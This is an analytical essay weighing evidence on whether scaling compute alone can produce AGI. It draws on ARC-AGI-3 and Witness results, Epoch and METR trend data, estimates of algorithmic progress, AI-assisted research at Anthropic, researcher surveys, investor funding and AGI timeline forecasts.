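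For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released only 25 games and deliberately made the private ones different, which prevents a model from reusing tricks specific to the public games. But a developer could still train a model on hundreds of other games that come without instructions, where it would practise exploring, guessing the goal and recovering from mistakes.

Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better logical reasoning. The Decoder thinks training aimed at this kind of game is also a plausible explanation. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. Astra, which came out even later, may also have benefited from such training.

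We should expect a model's gains to carry over to other unfamiliar tasks if it became better at adapting in general, but to be smaller on those tasks if it improved by practising one genre.

### Results outside ARC-AGI

The best check so far is Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, according to The Decoder, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It also did no better than Anthropic's Fable 5, although it led models of that class by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

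Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, and stating a game's rules before playing it does look more like recognizing the game than working it out. But Witness can't show what Anthropic trained on, and one person's private test is limited evidence about general ability. Testing Astra on Witness would be more informative than testing it again on ARC-AGI-3, where its score can't go any higher.

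New commercial games provide another kind of test. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in the card game Slay the Spire 2. The game was released after the model's training data ended, so that data can't have included a guide to it. The data may have included many guides to the first Slay the Spire, so the result is better evidence of applying old knowledge to a new case than of learning from nothing.

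Researchers can also ask a model to explain its answer. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC-AGI format, each built around a basic idea such as "inside" or "above". Some reasoning models matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text. But the rules they gave captured the intended idea less often than people's rules did, and more often relied on shortcuts that happened to work. Those models are now old, and newer ones might do better. Astra's notes from the ARC-AGI-3 games are encouraging, because in them Astra records which control moves which part and uses this to plan several moves ahead.

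Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, says in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a fixed goal that the player can reach in minutes. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn from colleagues who change their minds, and may not find out for a year whether a decision was right.

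## What the record of frontier systems shows

The progress since 2020 is evidence for scale only if added computing produced most of it. Advocates of scale often cite that progress because companies spent those years building ever larger computing clusters. But the models that now complete the ARC-AGI benchmark differ from GPT-3 in training data, training method and how long they reason before answering, as well as in size.

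### Five causes that changed together

We can divide the progress among five causes: training compute, algorithmic efficiency, data quality, reinforcement learning, and computation at answer time. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which grew faster than Cotra forecast. Data quality matters because a model learns more from some text than from other text of the same length. Computation at answer time lets a finished model reason for longer or make several attempts.

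Companies have little reason to change only one of these causes in a product, so a new release usually changes several and gives no controlled comparison. It can also be unclear which cause to credit for an improvement. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the case of a large model that writes training data for a smaller one. The smaller model then has better data, but that data depends on the larger model's compute.

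### How fast the systems have improved

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure. It estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 table this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which means it doubled about every five months. (A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

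Claude Mythos Preview reached a task length of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. For newer models, the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of task length. By that rule, Astra should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours.

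Training compute grew quickly too. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, roughly 1,600 times as much. *METR Time Horizons* describes an argument that sustaining this growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so chip purchases and AI progress would both slow. If capabilities kept improving at the same rate after compute growth slowed, that would be good evidence that compute had mattered less than it seems.

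### How much of the progress was compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analyses hundreds of published models and estimates that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while compute grew by a factor of about 10 million. Effective compute is the product of these two factors, so we compare their contributions using logarithms. Compute contributed 7 orders of magnitude and methods about 4.3, so compute provided about 62% of the growth. The paper says its analysis only weakly supports the view that compute mattered more.

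Later estimates of the efficiency gain are mostly lower. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the true gain may be about ten times smaller, because models with better methods also tended to be larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 times a year in the earlier work.

At these rates, methods would have become roughly 40 to 180 times as efficient in the five years since GPT-3, while compute grew by a factor of 1,600. Compute would then account for about 60% to 65% of the gain. If reasoning methods added another factor of 10, as Epoch AI estimates, compute's share would fall to between 50% and 55%.

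But Grok 4 was unusually large. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3 times its training compute. Had they kept pace with the largest runs, which were growing about fivefold a year, they would have used more than 50 times as much. If we repeat the calculation for a typical leading model of 2025, with the same assumptions about methods and reasoning, compute accounts for at most about a fifth of the gain over GPT-4. Compute's share of the gain therefore depends heavily on which two models we compare.

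### Better methods that need scale

These calculations also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training small language models and removing one improvement at a time, such as a newer optimizer or a different way of encoding word order. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before transformers, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for better data and other advances they did not test, the total at small scale stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

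Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers made the networks larger. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. Training with Chinchilla's balance of model size and data added a factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale, and everything else added a factor of about 2.6. Measured in logarithms, the transformer and Chinchilla gains make up 88% of the total.

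So a developer with very little compute benefited much less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain at 10^16 FLOP was perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that better hardware would have provided.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. If developers train larger and larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new, their efficiency doesn't improve relative to an ordinary transformer, but it seems to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with size.

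The credit can't be divided cleanly between compute and ideas. The same compute would have achieved far less without the transformer, which would itself have been a modest improvement without the compute. That fits Gwern's weak scale hypothesis, in which researchers have to find the right methods and each method then has to scale. The transformer is not a form of selection or lifetime learning, so its success doesn't particularly support either.

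The figure of 352 is much less certain than the direction of the result. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends to about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might reduce the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out RL, which soon became the most disputed part of the record.

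### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. The model disappointed the company, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-5 followed in August and was better at many useful tasks, although Epoch AI thinks it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the phase after pretraining that includes RL. In Epoch AI's simplified example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could match it by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on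 post-training.

There is strong evidence that enlarging the pretrained model had stopped being the cheapest way to improve it, but not that pretraining had stopped working. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 text models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months, so their methods were probably similar, which makes them unusually good for isolating the effect of pretraining compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used them to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction, but reinforcement learning offered larger gains for less money.

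The timing of the wider speed-up also seems to favour RL. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three accelerated. Those three were best described by a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. RL, longer reasoning and computation at answer time all increased within a few months, so their effects can't be separated using the trend alone. The date is also uncertain, because another Epoch AI analysis puts the change in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

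Proponents of scale reply that these newer methods are themselves scaled, and Epoch AI's figures support this. Tripling the compute for post-training was at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, and by one estimate developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, after which further growth would require a larger total budget. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

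The reply is right that RL needs a lot of computation. But under the scale hypothesis, general intelligence also needs no further ingredient of a different kind, and a reward for solving a problem is a different signal from the next word of a text. The record is therefore stronger evidence that large computation is necessary than that pretraining is sufficient. It does not confirm Sutton's view either, because he wants systems to keep learning after release.

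### Marcus on Meta and xAI

In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* (March 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that two of the most expensive experiments in history had failed. He judged Meta's latest model good but not great, and noted Elon Musk's admission that xAI "was not built right first time around" and had to be rebuilt from the foundations. Marcus took this as evidence against "pure scaling" and for the alternatives he had proposed in 2020, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world.

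The two cases show that money and chips aren't enough to produce a leading model. Epoch AI made a similar point about Llama 4 Behemoth, which took more compute than most of its rivals but did not clearly outperform them. However, a failed company is a poor test of a hypothesis about intelligence. Most of xAI's founders had left, and Musk was describing how the company was built, which could include its management, data and software as well as its reliance on scale. Meanwhile, other companies were getting much better results from large transformers, so something other than the general approach must explain part of the difference.

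Later releases weaken the argument. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, in April. In August xAI released Grok 4.6, which it claimed matched GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 9to5Mac. But a rebuilt laboratory may have changed its methods as well as its budget. More importantly, GPT-6 Astra came out six months after Marcus's article and surpassed everything available when he wrote it.

None of these models tests pure scaling, since they all came after RL for reasoning was introduced. If Marcus means only that larger pretrained models were not enough, the record from GPT-4.5 onwards mostly supports him. But it doesn't support his proposed replacement. When Astra wrote a route finder for a maze in ARC-AGI-3, it combined a neural network with explicit symbols, but it did so on its own, not because engineers had built that combination into it.

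### Could scaled systems invent what is missing?

A developer could agree that today's systems lack something important, such as continual learning, and still keep scaling them in the hope that the systems will discover it themselves. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* distinguishes between automated AI research that would only improve the current kind of AI faster and automated research that would change the kind of AI people build. The developer's hope depends on the second, because the first would not supply what is missing.

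The laboratories report rapid growth in this work. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Naam points out that in the same data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks and completed none autonomously.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a partial outside check. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

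If this is right, it is the clearest recent case of progress speeding up for a reason other than larger training runs. But outsiders can't check most of the argument, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

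The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The choice among Anthropic's own models matters too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) notes that someone who looks only at public releases could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

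Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what a doubling would imply. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose that compute and better methods normally contribute half of progress each. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast:

0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Researchers also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't provide. In her simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, she suggests that AI may be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

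Employees similarly said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the employees' figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's result also depends strongly on progress being twice as fast. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation implies that methods improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers work about 3 times as fast.

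Two months before METR's assessment, Naam argued that AI research is much harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. On OpenAI's own research tasks, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, whereas Epoch's rule of thumb would put that length at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam accepted that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but the gap is sixteenfold. He also calculated that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

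METR's findings also weaken his argument that there was no sign of acceleration. But they support his view on autonomy, since METR found that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

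However, Naam argues mainly against runaway improvement, which inventing a better learning algorithm might not require. A research team working three times as fast could find the algorithm years earlier even if the speed-up never increased. It is harder to tell whether AI assistance helps with this kind of discovery. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models have succeeded through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Like mathematics, it also has results that a program can check.

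That seems right for much of the work, such as making a training run cheaper, because a program can measure the saving within hours. It is less convincing for continual learning. An algorithm meant to help a system learn a job over six months may need a six-month test, and the job may have no clear score. Gundlach and colleagues add that if the best new methods show their advantage only at large scale, thousands of automated researchers running small experiments could discard the one that matters. To avoid this, they would need enough compute to test methods at large scale.

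If automated researchers did find an ingredient that scaling alone did not provide, supporters of selection could also claim some of the credit, because these researchers often work by generating many variants and keeping those that score best. But the result would be easier to interpret than most of the record so far, because it would show that scaling was a fast route to AGI and that the system that reached AGI also needed the new ingredient.

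## What researchers believe and what investors fund

In a survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a study of the field's future. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

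### What the AAAI question left open

The question was about "current AI approaches", but some journalists narrowed it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about large language models. Current approaches could also include RL and long reasoning at answer time, so someone who expected language models to fall short on their own but succeed with much more RL could have answered "likely".

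The answers also combine very different opinions. A researcher who thinks AGI needs only a better way of storing memories would give the same answer as someone who wants to replace neural networks. We don't know how many people the 76% represents, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies.

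Answers to other questions suggest that many of the doubters wanted a different architecture. 62% of respondents said that symbolic methods, such as explicit logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. AAAI's members have long worked on these methods, so a survey of machine-learning engineers might have given a lower figure.

Evolution had less support. Of the people who answered the questions on AI with bodies, 35% agreed that artificial evolution was a promising way to build it. That is about 50 people, and they presumably had an unusual interest in the subject. A larger share, 75%, thought that having a body was important for the future of AI research. The study's chapter on the topic argues that intelligence emerges, in evolution and in individual development, from a body's interaction with its environment, which is close to the adaptation hypothesis.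 But the chapter also says that an agent does not strictly need a body to learn about cause and effect.

AAAI published these results in March 2025, before GPT-5 and well before GPT-6 Astra, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters a similar question, about what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The highlights it published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) include the panel's dates for AGI but not its answers to that question.

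### What the best-known sceptics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped start the era of scaling with his work on AlexNet in 2012. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main complaint was that models generalize much worse than people do. That complaint is closer to the lifetime strand than to an objection about architecture. He also said he wanted a system that would learn a job by doing it.

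David Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue learning from experience, an approach he and Sutton have argued for. Sara Hooker, formerly of Google Brain and the AI company Cohere, co-founded Adaption Labs to build models that keep learning from new data. In *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (The Indian Express, 2026), she compares an untrained model to what a baby inherits and its training to what a person learns in a lifetime. She thinks continual learning today is mostly retraining on more data, which costs too much to do for every user.

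Hooker also says that scaling laws "are broken now", but the controlled experiments don't support this. When her interviewer pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still sees gains from pretraining, she replied that she doubted anyone would make their model four times larger in the next year, even if some gains remained. That is an argument about cost, and the record of GPT-4.5 supports it, but it doesn't show that the scaling laws have failed. She agrees with Amodei about RL, which she thinks gives a much better return on computation than pretraining.

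Yann LeCun's objection is mainly about architecture. In February 2025, while still at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). His new company, AMI Labs, wants to build models that predict the results of possible actions, so an agent can test a plan before carrying it out. There is some early evidence that this can work, since a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind from Meta, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. But these systems still plan only short, specific tasks.

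Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also expects a new architecture. In early 2026 he said he would bet that one still to be found will be as big an improvement over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus presents this as an admission that AGI needs such a breakthrough, but Altman doesn't say that in the remarks Marcus quotes. Someone could believe that a better architecture exists and also that the present one would reach AGI at greater expense. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, so a second improvement of that kind would make large computing clusters more valuable.

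### Those who expect present methods to be enough

Amodei is the most prominent person who expects AGI from roughly the present methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models drafted and researchers revised, uses him as its example of a "scaling maximalist". In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that models would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. He expects this to come from a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help build their successors, not from larger pretrained models alone. He also wants to extend RL to a wider mix of tasks.

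80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* makes a similar case more cautiously. The inputs that have driven progress, including computing power and the number of people working on algorithms, should keep growing until at least 2028. If recent trends in benchmark scores also continue, AI systems will complete projects that take people months. The argument also allows for new sources of progress, since one has appeared every couple of years, so it is closer to the weak scale hypothesis than to the strong one.

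Demis Hassabis is between the two groups. In Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence*, a podcast interview from December 2025, he bet that AGI would need both scaling and new ideas. *AGI, ASI, A*I* includes his remark that half of DeepMind's effort goes into scaling. He thinks present systems still lack some abilities, such as inventing a scientific hypothesis rather than proving someone else's. He said they can play Go at the level of a world champion, but questioned whether they could have invented the game.

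In the same collection of quotations, John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, says that "it's hard to know what we need". That may be the most defensible position, because if developers had declared three years earlier that they needed nothing new, they might have missed reasoning models and the use of software tools.

### Interests and investments

Nearly all of these people would gain from being right. Fortune notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware, and Amodei and Altman both run companies that need that money. Sutskever, Silver, LeCun and Hooker run companies that can't outspend the largest laboratories, so they need investors to believe that ideas matter more than size. Google can afford both enormous clusters and a large research staff, and would do well if Hassabis is right that AGI needs both. Academics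 would also gain if AGI needs an important new idea, because they could look for it without training a leading model, which few universities can do.

These interests are a reason to rely more on the arguments than on who is making them, but they don't show that anyone is insincere. LeCun published his alternative in 2022, years before he had a company to promote, and he probably founded AMI Labs because he believed in that alternative.

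The sums are similarly hard to interpret. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised roughly $1 billion in the first half of 2026, while Adaption Labs raised about $50 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is over 300 times what the three start-ups raised combined.

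Much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers or run existing AI products, and these can earn a profit even if AGI never arrives. The start-ups have little to sell yet and don't need to build their own data centres. The 300-fold difference in funding therefore doesn't mean that investors think scaling is 300 times as likely to succeed.

Investors can also fund a start-up that they think will probably fail. If success would multiply their money by 50, a 2% chance of success is enough to break even on average. The billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence therefore shows that some investors take learning from experience seriously, but they may still think it will probably fail. An investor can also back a laboratory on each side of the debate.

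The companies pursuing scale also fund some of the alternatives. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world", which combines an idea favoured by sceptics of scale with a great deal of computation. None of the three start-ups has presented evolution as its main method. Their investors are backing learning from experience or a new architecture, so selection has the least money as well as the least support in the AAAI survey.

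### How beliefs about the route affect the date

RAND calls the question of whether scaling is sufficient "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". People who think AGI needs significant work beyond scaling give dates that extend into the 2050s or later. Among the best-known researchers, though, the differences are smaller than we might expect:

| Forecaster | Expected route | What they were forecasting | Date |
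|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Present methods, with AI helping to improve them | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026 (written in 2024) |
| Hassabis | Scaling and new ideas | AGI that can also invent hypotheses | Three to five years after he spoke |
| LeCun | A new architecture | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", or much longer (October 2024) |
| Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | No single route | AI that beats a top professional at almost all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

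*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* reports Hassabis's estimate and calls it surprising so soon after a list of missing abilities. The estimate is consistent with that list if he expects researchers to find the missing ideas quickly.

The dates also refer to different milestones, and this can matter more than the route to AGI. RAND cites two median dates from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for milestones that some people would each call AGI. The date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

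The harder a missing ingredient would be to find, the more a forecast of AGI depends on whether present methods suffice. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 80% if present methods suffice and 30% if an ingredient is missing. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the overall chance at 55%. If they lower the probability that present methods suffice from 50% to 25%, the overall chance falls to 42.5%. But if the missing ingredient would be fairly easy to find, so that the second figure is 60% instead of 30%, the same change lowers the overall chance only from 70% to 65%.

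Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the delay would be short. It starts from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Transformers date from 2017, so by this rule they would last until about 2035, which the essay treats as an upper limit on the wait. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers now exist. If someone invented a new method in 2030, a large laboratory could quickly use it to train a network the size of a human brain.

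This argument is strongest for a new architecture that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data. *From AGI to ASI* is more doubtful, and calls forecasts beyond a change of method "quite vacuous" because nobody can say how much energy, computation or data an unknown method would need. A new method might also show its advantage only at large scale, and getting it there could mean rebuilding software designed for transformers. If an agent has to learn from the results of its actions over months, more chips won't let it finish sooner unless it can practise in a simulation.

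AGI timelines also depend on how big the missing idea is. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts advances into routine research, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of pretrained transformers. A person could agree with Hooker that continual learning is missing and still expect AGI almost as soon as Amodei does, if continual learning needs only a standard breakthrough.

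Some forecasters avoid the question by extending a trend. The AI Futures Model originally used METR's measurements of task length to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises the model and makes its forecasts slightly earlier. Extending a trend works well if the future resembles the past, including in how quickly researchers find new methods, but it would fail if the remaining step towards AGI were of a different kind from the earlier ones.

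### How the expert panel's forecasts have done

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a useful check on all this because some of its questions have short deadlines. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

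This miss looks worse than it was because the test had only 15 problems. A score of 33% is five correct answers, and 14% is about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by at least one model by only two.

But the panel was too cautious again in the spring of 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, a model would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, and that this figure would reach eight hours by 2030. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, but on May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam's rough estimate of 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra would mean that models had passed the eight-hour mark by September 2026, though he inferred it from other benchmarks.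 The institute had found earlier that experts and skilled forecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

These errors are a reason to expect faster progress on tasks like those current systems already do. They are weaker evidence that the panel's date for AGI is too late, because someone who thinks an ingredient is missing could expect both rapid progress on programming tests and a long wait for AGI. The panel is also far from certain about that date. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do, or roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

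The median also hides a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Even so, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.
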